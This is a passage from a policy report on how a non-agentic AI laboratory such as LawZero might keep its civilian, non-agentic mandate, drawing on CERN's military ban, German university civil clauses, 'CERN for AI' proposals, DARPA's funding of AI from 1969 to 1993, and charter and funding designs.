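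The members have rewritten Article II once. In December 1967 the Council proposed changes that would let CERN build a second laboratory with a much larger accelerator. The Council wrote in its resolution, held in the German Bundestag's records, that it wanted to keep the "spirit" of the convention. The changes took effect just over three years later and did not alter the military ban. The ban has the same wording in the treaty text published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1960) and in the one Slovenia's official gazette printed as the country prepared to join (Uradni list, 2025).

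The ban has rarely been tested openly, and public cases of a member government asking CERN for military work are hard to find. Yugoslavia left in 1961 and Spain in 1969, both over money, and Spain returned in 1983. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the CERN Council let its cooperation agreement with Russia expire in November 2024. This brought foreign policy into CERN's decisions but did not require any physicist to do military work.

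### Why CERN's ban has lasted

The treaty makes the ban very hard to remove, but this does not explain why governments seem never to have tried. Like CERN, the European Space Agency (ESA) has a treaty and many paying members. Its convention limits it to "exclusively peaceful purposes", but satellites are extremely useful to armies. ESA's members kept those words but came to read them as allowing defence, and in November 2025 they agreed to fund a satellite programme for both military and civilian users.

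Having a treaty and many funders was therefore not enough to keep ESA out of defence. The difference in wording probably mattered too, because governments can easily call a defensive army peaceful but would struggle to argue that an army's needs are not military requirements.

Having many funders protects CERN from pressure from any one of them. If a government left because it couldn't redirect CERN's research, CERN would lose at most about a fifth of its income. It would have at least a year to adjust, because a withdrawal takes effect at the end of the following financial year. By contrast, Canada and Germany each supply about half of LawZero's public money. But many funders can change their minds together, as the EU's governments did when they unanimously agreed to leave the civilian-only rule out of their next research programme.

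Open publication makes CERN less attractive to a defence ministry because rival armies can read the same results, but it does not stop armed forces from using them. The World Wide Web began at CERN, which in 1993 made the software free for anyone to use, and armed forces worldwide now depend on the Web.

The ban has probably survived mainly because of what CERN studies. Its experiments concern particles at energies far above those in a nuclear bomb, and they have not produced a weapon in 70 years. Governments that wanted nuclear weapons had their own laboratories for them, and the convention lets members withhold information from CERN for security reasons, so they have given up almost nothing by keeping the ban.

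In 1953, nuclear physics was the science that mattered most to armies. CERN's founders discussed building a shared nuclear reactor early on, but chose accelerators and fundamental physics instead. This made the ban on military work easier to keep, because that part of nuclear science had little military use. If it had become militarily useful, the treaty would have mattered much more, because one government could have stopped all the others from changing the ban.

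### Civil clauses and their weak enforcement

Deutschlandfunk's *Zivilklausel* reports that about 70 German institutions had a civil clause (*Zivilklausel*) or a similar commitment in 2023, and that the clauses rule out research money from the arms industry. Many are in a university's basic regulations. The university's senate, an elected body of professors, other staff and students, can change these regulations. State parliaments can also put a clause in their higher education laws. North Rhine-Westphalia required its universities to have one until 2019, when a new majority made the clauses optional.

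Most of these clauses have little force. The University of Kassel's clause had committed all research and teaching to exclusively peaceful aims since 2013, but the university said it was only ever an appeal to researchers, as WNOZ's *Zivilklausel an Uni Kassel* reports. Thirteen years after the clause was introduced, employees who wanted to keep it asked for an elected ethics commission to enforce it, with decisions that would bind the university, according to Zivile Universität Kassel's *Für eine starke Zivilklausel an der Uni Kassel*.

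Two larger universities in the same state, Hesse, have kept their clauses by reading them loosely. Frankfurt says the German constitution lets researchers largely choose their own subjects, whatever the university's regulations contain. The Technical University of Darmstadt calls its clause an ethical guide that does not exclude military research in principle. WNOZ's *Diese Hochschulen in Hessen halten an Zivilklausel fest* reports both positions and a much stricter one at Geisenheim University, which says it works only for civilian purposes and sees no reason to discuss a change. Geisenheim specialises in wine, food and horticulture, so it can keep a strict ban for much the same reason as CERN.

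The best-known disputes over breaches took place in Bremen. The university's 1986 clause was voluntary, and arguments about its work with arms companies continued until the state parliament wrote the rule into law in 2015. Whether later work breached the rule depends on what "peaceful" means. Under a generous reading, research on satellite systems with military uses still counted as peaceful, as did a professorship paid for by OHB, a space and defence company, and direct cooperation with the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces. According to taz's *Zeitenwende an Bremer Hochschulen*, the justification for this cooperation was that the Bundeswehr is a defensive army and therefore serves peace.

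Jan Wörner, president of Germany's academy of engineering, thinks no rule could separate civilian from military research, because any research can have both uses. He also argues that a country under threat needs innovation to defend itself. His first point is a good objection to a clause that covers every later use of the results. It is a weaker objection to a clause that covers who funds the research and for what purpose, because a university can usually find out whether a tank manufacturer has commissioned a project.

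### How universities lose their clauses

On 4 November 2026, the University of Kassel's senate removed the reference to civilian purposes from the university's regulations, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Änderung der Grundordnung* (2026). The new wording encourages researchers to contribute to peaceful coexistence and to remember that civilian and military uses are hard to separate. taz's *Zivilklauseln unter Druck* reports that 82 per cent supported the old clause in a non-binding student ballot the month before.

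The university said the proposal came from members of its senate. But Hesse's science minister had long called for a debate about civil clauses, and two arms manufacturers, Rheinmetall and KNDS, employ about 4,700 people in Kassel. Students who opposed the change feared the university would depend on these companies for money. The senate could remove the clause by its own vote, so neither the minister nor the companies needed the power to give it orders.

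Bremen's clause is harder to remove because it is in state law. The conservative CDU asked parliament to delete it in 2024 and again in September 2026, when parliament refused. But Henrike Müller of the Greens, who proposed putting the clause in the law, is now Bremen's science minister and considers it out of date. She commissioned a legal opinion from Volker Epping, a law professor and president of the University of Hannover, who concluded in July 2026 that the clause was unconstitutional.

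The CDU and the liberal FDP have since announced plans to challenge the law in Bremen's constitutional court. If they win, they will not need a majority in parliament to remove the clause. The Left and the Social Democrats still defend it. Tim Sültenfuß of the Left told taz that a civil clause that applies only in peacetime is redundant, and that researchers need its protection most when governments and companies press them to do military work.

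The pressure in Bremen concerns AI. The city hosted a major international AI conference in August 2026, and arms and aerospace companies employ about 10,000 people there. The civil clause binds the university's AI researchers, but it does not stop them from building agents, and neither does the EU's rule.

Support for strict clauses has also weakened where governments still want universities to promote peace. In January 2026 the government of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern proposed asking universities, in a "peace clause", to consider how others might use their research. According to MOPO's *Streit um Hochschulgesetz*, the CDU complained that this would discourage work for the arms industry, and the science ministry replied that the wording did not exclude military research. A laboratory could therefore adopt such a clause and still accept weapons contracts.

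### Bavaria's law and the court challenge

Bavaria went further in July 2024 with a law to support the Bundeswehr. It provided that universities should cooperate with the armed forces, and must do so if the science ministry, after a request from the Bundeswehr, found this necessary for national security. It also allowed research results to be used for the military purposes of Germany and its NATO allies, and prohibited universities from restricting research to civilian uses.

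About 200 people and organisations, including a teachers' union, challenged the law. In *Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026* (2026), the state's constitutional court struck down the duty to cooperate on request, because only the federal parliament can make laws on defence and because the duty violated academic freedom. The court left in place the general instruction that universities should cooperate.

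The judges found the challenge to the ban on civil clauses inadmissible, so they never formally upheld the ban, but their reasoning favours the government. They argued that a civil clause restricts what scientists may study, so forbidding it gives each scientist more freedom. In their view, scientists who want to do only civilian research can still refuse military work, and a university cannot use its academic freedom to limit that of its researchers.

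The judges also narrowed the provision on military use. It only prevents a university from using a civil clause to stop inventors who want to offer their results to the military. The Bundeswehr still needs a scientist's permission to take their results.

The plaintiffs had also argued that the ban violated universities' right to govern themselves. The court did not rule on this argument because only a university could sue on the basis of such a right, if it exists, and none had joined the challenge. A Bavarian university could still sue, but perhaps none wants to. Stemmler reports in *Zum Abschuss freigegeben* that Maria Feckl of the peace organisation DFG-VK said no university in the state had a civil clause. Sonntagsblatt's *Gerichtsurteil* reported in March 2026 that the plaintiffs planned to study the judgment and discuss further steps. The ban on civil clauses remains in force.

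These clauses are easier to remove than CERN's ban because a university senate or a single state parliament can change them, and few have any means of enforcement. Universities also cover engineering and computer science, which armies want. The constitutional argument applies more to universities, because their professors have a right to choose their own research. LawZero hires people to work on a stated purpose, so its employees would have a much weaker claim that a civil clause violated their freedom. If LawZero worked with a Bavarian university, it could probably limit a joint project to civilian purposes by contract, but it could not ask the whole university to adopt a civil clause.

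### Plans for a "CERN for AI"

CERN's success has inspired several proposals for a large public AI laboratory in Europe. The Science|Business opinion article *The European Commission is playing with words* describes CERN as a "proven blueprint" and calls for a research centre to restore Europe's technological sovereignty. The most detailed plan is *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), published by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels. It proposes an institution for trustworthy general-purpose AI that would cost €30–35 billion in its first three years.

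Despite the name, much of the design comes from the US military's DARPA. Programme directors would have wide freedom to fund ambitious projects lasting five to seven years. Universities and companies across Europe would do the less sensitive work. In-house teams would handle projects with dangerous dual-use potential, usually in secure facilities and with very little outside collaboration. Petropoulos and colleagues give the example of cybersecurity research that could be used for attacks.

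The laboratory would open-source its models at first. Once their capabilities became too dangerous for that, it would license the models to approved companies in return for funding. If the risk grew further, it would keep the most powerful models on its own computers and let customers use them only through a service it controlled.

| | CERN | CFG's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | A treaty | A Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body |
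| Military work | Prohibited | Sensitive dual-use research takes place in-house |
| Results | Must be published or made generally available | Less open as models become more dangerous |
| Control | Member states, with one vote each | Member countries, advised by two independent expert boards |
| AI agents | No rule | Possible projects include an AI manager for power grids |

The laboratory's legal form could matter more than its resemblance to CERN. EU governments can normally create or change a Joint Undertaking by qualified majority. A majority that wanted more defence research could therefore change the laboratory's mandate over Austria's objection, which it could not do at CERN.

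Petropoulos and colleagues recognise the danger of mission drift and would reserve at least a quarter of spending on staff and computing for fundamental research, including work on understanding AI models, because they expect managers to prefer quick results. This would protect fundamental research from commercial projects, but not keep the research civilian or stop the rest of the laboratory from building agents. The grid manager would coordinate millions of power sources, batteries and appliances within milliseconds. Nobody could approve each action at that speed, so the system would be an agent, even though its purpose would be purely civilian.

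Security is among the plan's main attractions for governments. The first report from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), *CERN for AI*, credited to the International Center for Future Generations, already called the development of advanced AI in Europe a "geopolitical and security priority". CFG's campaign page, also titled *CERN for AI*, promises systems that protect Europe against cyber attacks, disinformation and terrorism. Police forces and civilian agencies could use all of these systems, but a defence ministry would also be interested in them. In a submission to the European Commission, CFG suggests that the EU's RAISE programme could become the laboratory's research hub.

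Another proposal, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Martinet, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), has 29 authors, including Bengio. It proposes that middle powers pool their computers, data and researchers. It estimates that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent, and warns that countries that avoid American and Chinese AI to stay independent could fall behind economically and militarily. Its precedents are CERN, which may not do military work, and Airbus, which sells military aircraft, so governments following these examples could either ban military work or allow it.

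### Where the comparison with CERN fails

An accelerator has one main use, takes years to build and is hard to hide, and CERN's largest machine has no obvious use in weapons. The computers in an AI laboratory, by contrast, could train a model of protein folding one week and a model that identifies enemy vehicles the next, with no change visible from outside the building. A military ban there would need inspectors who could examine the models and the work on the machines.

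CERN's duty to publish also helps enforce its ban on military work, because secret weapons work would break both rules. In an AI laboratory, the two rules can conflict. Suppose the laboratory's model can break into almost any computer system. If the laboratory publishes the model, every army and criminal group can use it. If it keeps the model secret, a government with access gains an advantage over its rivals, and outsiders cannot check how that government uses it. The laboratory could publish its methods and safety tests without the model itself, but a detailed enough description might help others build a copy.

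CERN's founders avoided much of this problem by choosing accelerators over reactors. An AI laboratory could make a similar choice by studying only how existing models work, which would be less useful to an army than a new model. CFG has instead chosen general-purpose AI because it expects this to be useful almost everywhere in the economy. Scientist AI, which is meant to be useful in every science, has the same difficulty. Governments that joined a treaty for a laboratory building either kind of system would have to give up something of military value, and they would probably insist on a word like "peaceful" that they could reinterpret later.

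Even CERN's stricter wording would not keep a laboratory from building agents. Article II does not stop CERN from letting an AI agent run its accelerators, as some American laboratories hope to do with theirs. The article's list of permitted activities is a more useful model for a non-agentic mandate, because CERN's governments must agree before the laboratory can do anything not on it. They had to amend the convention just to build a second particle physics laboratory. A treaty that permitted an AI laboratory only to build predictors and test other people's systems would likewise require governments to agree before the laboratory could build agents, provided the treaty defined a predictor strictly enough to exclude one running in an agent loop.

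## US military funding of AI research from 1969 to 1993

The US Defense Department redirected university AI research by changing the terms of its grants. It could do this without amending any university's charter, whereas CERN's governments had to amend a treaty before the laboratory could build a second accelerator. The department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, renamed DARPA in 1972) supplied most of the country's AI funding from the 1960s to the 1990s, so its terms affected nearly the whole field.

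### Loose funding in the 1960s

The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the first AI workshop, at Dartmouth College in 1956, with a grant of US$7,500. ARPA opened a computing office in 1962 and was soon spending far more. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing, one ARPA project at MIT had an annual budget of US$2.3 million and spent about a third of it on AI. The AI share alone was roughly 100 times the Rockefeller grant each year, and ARPA attached few specific objectives to the money.

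J.C.R. Licklider, the psychologist who set up the office, had a military reason for the spending. He thought AI would be essential to command-and-control systems, which officers use to follow a battle and give orders. But he thought this reason justified almost everything AI researchers wanted to study, from proving theorems to understanding English. For 10 to 15 years, the leading researchers could regard their work as, in the National Research Council's words, "essentially unfettered by immediate applications".

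ARPA funded both predictors and agents. It helped pay for DENDRAL, a Stanford University program that worked out the likely structure of a molecule from chemical measurements. Chemists then decided what to do with the answer. ARPA also paid for Shakey, a robot built at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). Shakey was an early agent that planned a route through a set of rooms and then followed it. SRI hoped the research would lead to machines that could collect information in hostile surroundings.

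The freedom had limits. ARPA gave most of the money to four institutions (MIT, Carnegie Tech, Stanford and SRI). No rule protected the freedom, and it lasted only as long as the officials in ARPA's computing office believed in it.

### The Mansfield Amendment

During the Vietnam War, many Americans came to think that the military had too much influence over university science. Mike Mansfield, the Democratic majority leader in the Senate, wanted civilian agencies to pay for more of it. In November 1969 Congress adopted his amendment as section 203 of *Public Law 91-121*, which authorised the Defense Department's research budget. Under section 203, the department could fund a research project only if the project had "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

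The rule covered only the money authorised in that Act, for the fiscal year ending in June 1970. In October 1970 Congress replaced it with a much looser test. Research now needed only what the Secretary of Defense judged to be "a potential relationship to a military function or operation". U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-441* (1970) applies this test to contractors' independent research, and Congress adopted the same standard for the Defense Department's research in general.

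Mansfield asked Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), to find out what his amendment had done. GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* reports that the Defense Department and its agencies reviewed about 6,600 basic research projects, and that the Army, Navy and Air Force disqualified 434 of them. About half of these were using 1970 funds, which totalled US$8.8 million, about 2 per cent of that year's budget for basic research. The Navy ended a 14-year study of how diet prevents tooth decay because most sailors left the service too soon to benefit. The Air Force ended almost all of its nuclear physics programme.

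ARPA reviewed 403 projects and disqualified none. It asked its managers to name at least one military application for each project, and they always found one. ARPA had committed nearly US$9.6 million to one project, on computer tools for behavioural scientists, that GAO thought might belong with the civilian National Science Foundation. The department had never defined a "direct and apparent" relationship, and military officials told GAO that the right phrases could make nearly any project sound relevant. Applicants to the European Union's civilian research programme have the opposite incentive, to leave out any military use.

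None of ARPA's AI researchers therefore lost their grants because of the review. Its documented effect on them was a new requirement for a written statement of each project's military relevance. ARPA had begun to change before Congress acted. Its director testified that in late 1967 and early 1968 he and his deputy had gone through all its projects, looking for those that could make a real military difference and redirecting the rest toward defence where possible.

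Larry Roberts, who took over ARPA's computing office in 1969, gave AI its own line in the budget. This made the research easier for the Pentagon and Congress to examine, and ARPA began to ask for interim reports and more tangible results. Funding for MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon (formerly Carnegie Tech) hardly fell.

The National Research Council gives the amendment more weight than the audit does. It says the military quickly reduced some of its support for basic research, and Roberts and his successors had to justify AI by its immediate usefulness to the armed forces. Members of Congress asked why the Pentagon was paying for programs that played chess, and many researchers felt constrained.

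Both accounts could be right, because the auditors counted only projects that already existed in early 1970. They could not count proposals that scientists never wrote because they expected ARPA to reject them. But Roberts's new budget line, the 1967 policy change and the mood of the Vietnam years would also have discouraged such proposals, so nobody can say how much of the change in climate was due to the law.

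Mansfield's law was intended to reduce the military's influence on universities, and it partly did, since the National Science Foundation took over several of the Pentagon's basic research programmes in computer science. But the AI groups that stayed with ARPA had to try harder to show that their work had military uses, so the law probably made their research more military.

### Robots lose their funding

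The demand for military relevance did not yet favour work on agents. In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill wrote a sceptical report on AI for his government's research council, criticising robotics most harshly. The Pentagon then set up its own panel, which raised some of the same doubts, and DARPA moved money out of robotics. This badly hurt SRI, where the builders of the robot Shakey had made lasting advances in planning and machine vision. Saul Amarel, who later ran DARPA's computing office, thought Lighthill's report had no effect in the United States, so the panel or DARPA's own managers may have been more responsible for the shift.

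DARPA wanted military results, and in the 1970s it turned away from agents because they did not work well enough to be useful. It could also turn away from predictors. In 1971 Roberts had started a five-year project to make computers understand continuous speech, at US$3 million a year. One of its systems, Carnegie Mellon's HARPY, came close to the original goals and may have exceeded them, but the participants had not agreed in advance on how to test it. DARPA let the project end without funding the planned second stage. Licklider later said that the researchers had met their main objectives but had failed to produce a conspicuously good device.

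### The Strategic Computing Initiative

DARPA returned to AI on a much larger scale in 1983. Over the next ten years it spent an extra US$1 billion on computer research in the hope of achieving machine intelligence, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), the main history of the programme. DARPA commissioned the book but then withdrew its funding, and it never gave the two historians full access to its files.

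Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to advance every level of computing together, from chip design to intelligent software. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, had to get the money from Congress, so he linked Kahn's idea to President Ronald Reagan's military build-up and to fears that Japan would overtake the United States in computing. He also insisted on military applications with target dates. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, which draws on Roland and Shiman's interviews, Cooper thought that a better "technology base" would mean little to people outside computing unless they could see what weapons and capabilities it would give a commander.

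DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the programme's founding plan, explains how military applications would "pull" general research along. DARPA would choose a demanding military machine, such as a self-driving vehicle. The vehicle would need to recognise roads and obstacles, so DARPA would set targets for computer vision. The vision software would need far more computing power than existing machines had, so DARPA would also set targets for parallel computers and their chips. Each target had a deadline that fitted the next demonstration. The Department of Energy now uses its list of challenges for the Genesis Mission in a similar way.

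The plan allocated military applications only US$6 million of the US$50 million budgeted for 1984 and US$27 million of the US$150 million for 1986, or 12 and 18 per cent respectively. Most of the rest was for general technology and infrastructure. A university group could spend its whole grant on computer vision without working on a military vehicle, but the vehicle's timetable still influenced which problems the group studied.

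The National Research Council gives figures for all federal spending on AI research, in millions of dollars:

| | 1984 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 44 | 86 |
| Applied research | 62 | 188 |
| Applied share of the total | 58% | 69% |

Funding for basic research nearly doubled, so Strategic Computing did not deprive it of money, but funding for applied research grew faster. Part of the difference arose because officials classed everything in Strategic Computing as applied, whatever the scientists were doing. Even excluding the programme, the applied share rose from 22 to 46 per cent, which suggests that federal funders in general were becoming less willing to support open-ended work.

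Strategic Computing also changed who did the research. About 60 per cent of its money went to industry, and more than 20 of its 30 main contractors for software and AI were established defence companies.

### What the three applications achieved

DARPA planned one application for each armed service: the Autonomous Land Vehicle for the Army, the Pilot's Associate for the Air Force and a battle-management system for the Navy.

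The Autonomous Land Vehicle was the clearest attempt to build an agent. DARPA imagined that such vehicles might one day carry out reconnaissance and attack missions without a crew or remote operator. The prototype, an eight-wheeled truck full of computers, ran an agent loop in which it took a picture of the road, estimated where the edges were, chose a path, steered along it and then took another picture.

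*The Autonomous land vehicle (ALV) preliminary road-following demonstration* (Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues, 1985) describes how engineers at the defence company Martin Marietta gave their first road-following demonstration near Denver in May 1985. The vehicle covered about a kilometre at walking pace. It later drove farther and faster, avoided obstacles and crossed some open country. According to the National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), the vehicle was the next major advance in outdoor autonomous driving after the laboratory robots of the 1970s. But it never came close to carrying out a reconnaissance mission on its own, and the Army did not adopt it.

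The Pilot's Associate was meant to help fighter pilots when they had more information than they had time to process. It would monitor the aircraft, assess threats, suggest tactics and carry out some routine tasks that the pilot had authorised, so it was partly an adviser and partly an agent. Teams led by Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas got versions working in flight simulators. The Air Force never put the system into a combat aircraft, but later research on cockpit software used some of the ideas.

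The Navy got the most practical result. DARPA planned a system for a group of ships around an aircraft carrier and also developed one for the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii. One program in the headquarters system, FRESH, tracked which ships were ready for duty. If a destroyer broke down, FRESH suggested a replacement and showed what problems the change would cause elsewhere, and the staff decided what to do.

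The application that came closest to everyday use was therefore military but not an agent. The same is true of DART, a planning tool that helped the US military schedule troop and supply movements in the 1991 Gulf War. A former ARPA director reportedly said that DART alone had justified the agency's entire investment in AI. Commanders valued a program that could work out the consequences of a plan, and they did not need it to give orders for them.

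The land vehicle and much of the Pilot's Associate were different because they were built to deal with speed and danger. An unmanned vehicle that had to wait for instructions would be of little use once the enemy jammed its radio. In such cases the military's needs led directly to agents, so a rule against military work would also have kept a laboratory from working on these agents.

### Working for the next demonstration

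The schedule of demonstrations affected the research behind the vehicle. Suppose an engineer has two vision programs. One keeps the vehicle on the road 80 per cent of the time, wherever it drives. The other does so 99 per cent of the time on the test track and 30 per cent elsewhere. The first is better research, but an engineer who must impress generals and journalists at the test track in May will choose the second.

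Changes in sunlight and shadow could confuse Martin Marietta's software, so its engineers spent much of their time making the vehicle work on one stretch of road before each deadline. University researchers were developing better methods, but the company had little time to try them. Roland and Shiman titled their account of this period "The Tyranny of the Demonstration".

DARPA recognised the problem and gave Carnegie Mellon a larger part in developing a new generation of vision systems. The university had its own vehicle, Navlab, and faced fewer public deadlines. In 1989 researchers there trained a small neural network to steer Navlab from examples of human driving, an early step toward today's self-driving cars. The pressure to give demonstrations thus came from how DARPA managed the contract, and DARPA could relax it without giving up the application.

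Computer scientists also objected from outside. Mark Stefik, who assessed Strategic Computing in 1985, took the end of the speech project as a warning against imposing short-term goals and milestones on an immature field. Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that opposed many military uses of computing, argued in 1984 that DARPA wanted machines to handle unexpected situations in war, but that programmers could not prepare them for such situations. They were especially alarmed by a passage about defence against nuclear missiles in DARPA's plan, where the agency predicted "almost complete reliance" on automated systems because people would react too slowly.

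Ornstein had helped build the ARPANET, ARPA's precursor to the internet, so he was not against all military funding. He and his colleagues feared machines that would fail while following orders, whereas Bengio worries about capable machines with goals of their own, which nobody knew how to build in 1984.

Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing never achieved machine intelligence but did produce some remarkable technical successes, especially in computers that used many processors at once. DARPA kept these, dropped the weaker parts and renamed the effort high-performance computing. Its new goals were "grand challenges" such as predicting the weather. As before, DARPA turned from agents to predictors because the agents had not worked. AI companies that had built their business on the programme suffered. The market for special computers that ran the AI language LISP collapsed, partly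 because cheaper general-purpose machines had caught up.

### The case that military money left research free

Many researchers remembered ARPA's funding with gratitude. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1984 that ARPA had let his university build up its research "in whatever fashion we thought best". Much of what he and others built with the money was civilian. ARPA paid for research on time-sharing, which let many people use one computer at once, and for the ARPANET. LISP, which John McCarthy developed at MIT with military support, influenced later programming languages, including Java.

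Speech recognition is an even better example, because it came from a DARPA project that had a fixed goal, a machine that understood speech, and ended in disappointment. DARPA left James and Janet Baker, two graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, free to test a purely statistical method that most AI researchers there thought was wrong. Their method soon outperformed its rivals, and they eventually founded Dragon Systems, which was selling dictation software to the public by the 1990s.

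Roland and Shiman write that DARPA justified its programmes on national security grounds when Congress or the armed services demanded it, but in practice "cared little" whether a technology was military or civilian. Such a funder can be good for scientists, and may interfere less than a civilian ministry that wants jobs and exports.

Newell's and McCarthy's recollections are strong evidence that military funding need not ruin a laboratory, but weaker evidence that a laboratory with a narrow mandate would be safe. They had no mandate to defend and were free to study whatever interested them, including agents. They also belonged to the small group that ARPA favoured most, and they were recalling the years before it tightened its terms. SRI's robotics group would presumably have described military funding less favourably in 1975.

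### How the position has changed

The biggest difference today is the scale of private funding. Strategic Computing cost about US$100 million a year on average, while several American technology companies now each spend tens of billions of dollars a year, largely on computing for AI. Government spending is hard to compare exactly because, according to the US think tank SCSP (2024), the government does not report its spending on AI research in a standard, timely or accurate way. Even so, no defence agency could now redirect the whole field by changing its grant terms, as DARPA once could.

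Private funding gives scientists who dislike military work an option they lacked in 1970, when the only large American alternatives to ARPA were other public agencies. It helps scientists who dislike agents much less, because the companies with the most money are building them. Private funding has therefore increased the pressure on non-agentic laboratories to work on agents, while reducing the pressure to do military work.

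Agents also work much better than they did in the 1980s. DARPA lost interest in self-driving vehicles when its contractors could not supply one that drove reliably across country, so a laboratory that resisted a request to work on them only had to wait. Laboratories today cannot count on such a loss of interest, because companies already sell agents that work.

A laboratory that builds non-agentic AI may also depend more on the state than the rest of the field does. Companies will pay for predictors that improve their products, but they have less reason to support a laboratory that refuses to develop those products further. LawZero already gets most of its known funding from two governments, so a change in their terms could affect it about as much as ARPA's change affected Stanford and MIT.

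## Charter, oversight and funding terms that could protect a non-agentic mandate

ARPA's researchers could study what they liked only as long as its officials approved. A non-agentic laboratory can ask its funders for a firmer guarantee, but a government that agrees gives up some of its own freedom, and there are serious arguments against doing so.

### Should a government tie its own hands?

The main objection to binding promises is democratic, since taxpayers in 2031 will have as much right to direct a public laboratory as taxpayers had in 2026, and they will know more about AI. ARIA cancelled an £18 million competition within months because models had improved faster than its programme director expected, and a mandate written this year could become outdated just as quickly. Opponents also argue that rivals will build agents anyway, so a government that holds back only weakens itself.

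Supporters of such terms often compare a government to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, writing about constitutions, thought this comparison failed. He argued that Ulysses knew what he wanted and feared a moment of weakness, whereas citizens who disagree about a policy are not being weak. Binding them to an earlier decision lets the side that won the first vote win all the later ones.

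The supporters have a better argument from economics. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that a government free to reconsider its policy at every step can end up worse off, even if it always does what seems best at the time, because people expect it to reconsider. Suppose a researcher would accept half her salary to work on AI that will never become an agent or a weapon. If she expects ministers to drop that limit within five years, she stays where she is, and the laboratory hires people who don't mind losing the limit. When a minister later asks for agents, few of the staff object.

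A government that commits one laboratory to non-agentic work can still respond to rivals by buying agents from a company or funding a second laboratory to build them. If everyone else is building agents, one more agent laboratory adds little, while a working non-agentic alternative would be rare.

The best reply is that people and computers are hard to replace in a crisis. If a rogue agent were spreading and only LawZero's staff could build a reliable guardrail for the defenders' own agents, a ministry could not wait for another laboratory to learn how.

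That is a good reason to allow an emergency exception, but a narrow one would be enough. Under Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988, for example, the federal government can declare an international emergency and take control of property and services. Parliament can revoke the declaration, which lapses after 60 days unless the government extends it, and an inquiry must follow. The argument from emergencies does not require a minister to have the same power in an ordinary budget year, which is when Peter Kyle wrote to the Turing Institute.

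### A definition that outsiders can test

Someone outside the laboratory should be able to check whether a system is non-agentic without asking what its developers intended. Three questions about the finished system would do most of the work:

1. Does the system carry out actions that a model's output has selected, without a person deciding on them?
2. Does the result go back into the system so that it can select another action?
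3. Did the developers reward the model for the effects of its answers on the world?

If the answers to questions 1 and 2 are both yes, the system contains an agent loop. If the answer to question 3 is yes, the model may have acquired goals of its own, even if the system has no agent loop.

A non-agentic mandate would allow a spam filter, which deletes messages without asking anyone but does not use the result to choose its next action. It would exclude a thermostat, which is unreasonable but harmless because an AI laboratory does not need to make thermostats. A guardrail is harder to classify because it works inside another system's loop, so the mandate needs an explicit exception for it.

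A definition like this mostly protects the mandate from new appointees, since a new director could no longer decide that "non-agentic" applies only to the model. It also makes it harder for a funder to get an agent under another name, as officials might try to do by removing the word "agents" from a request without changing what they want built.

The phrase "without a person deciding" is the weak point. A company could employ someone to click "approve" 5,000 times a day, and the system would pass the test while still behaving like an agent. Definitions also become outdated, so a laboratory could let its board tighten the tests by an ordinary vote but loosen them only through the procedure for changing the laboratory's purpose.

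### Purpose locks

A purpose lock makes an organisation's stated aims harder to change than its other rules. Nonprofit status is a weak purpose lock. Nonprofits may not pay profits to the people who control them, a rule that the legal scholar Henry Hansmann named the nondistribution constraint in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). He argued that this rule makes nonprofits more trustworthy when customers cannot judge quality themselves. The constraint removes one motive for abandoning the mission, but it does not stop a funder from pressing for different research.

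A supermajority rule is stronger. If LawZero incorporated under Canada's federal nonprofit statute, it could require more than the statutory two-thirds vote to change its purpose. With its six directors as the only members, two-thirds means four votes and four-fifths would mean five. However, under the same statute a simple majority of members can remove a director, whatever the articles provide, so members without enough votes to change the purpose could still replace the directors who interpret it.

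A charter protects a lab's mandate better if changing it requires an outside body's consent. Some companies give a foundation a "golden share", which carries no right to profits but lets the foundation veto a sale or a change of purpose. In England, a charitable company needs written consent from the Charity Commission to change its purposes. Such requirements block legal direction through the members, as well as the slower method of appointing friendly directors who then amend the charter. But they protect only what the charter contains, and the Turing Institute had never promised to stay out of defence.

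*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by the Danish economist Steen Thomsen and colleagues, found that companies owned by foundations, a form of locked ownership, survived longer than others and replaced their managers less often. But a company can survive without keeping to its purpose, and most of these companies sell ordinary products that ministers don't want to redirect.

OpenAI is a closer but discouraging comparison. Its nonprofit board had full legal control when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and within five days he was back and most of the directors were leaving. To restructure its commercial arm later, OpenAI had to negotiate with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who won safety conditions but let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025. Requiring outside consent thus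 gave the public more than the board's own powers had, but anyone designing protections for a mandate should assume that staff and funders can force a board to back down if it has only legal authority.

A guardian with the power to block changes to the mandate should have to give its reasons in public and reconsider when the laboratory produces new evidence. Otherwise, if research showed that a certain kind of agent was safer than any predictor, the guardian could keep refusing the change and protect the mandate at the expense of safety.

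### Several funders, staggered grants and an endowment

Canada and Germany have each offered LawZero about C$150 million, on top of roughly C$50 million in known donations. According to rbb's *Bundesdigitalministerium* (2026), the German state secretary Thomas Jarzombek put each country's contribution slightly higher, at €100 million.

If each state pays C$150 million, and LawZero spreads this money and the donations evenly over five years, its annual income would be C$70 million, with C$30 million from each state and C$10 million from donors. Losing one state would then cut its income by about 43 per cent. The cut would be between 42 and 44 per cent using the other published figures.

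| What happens | Share of yearly income lost |
|---|---|
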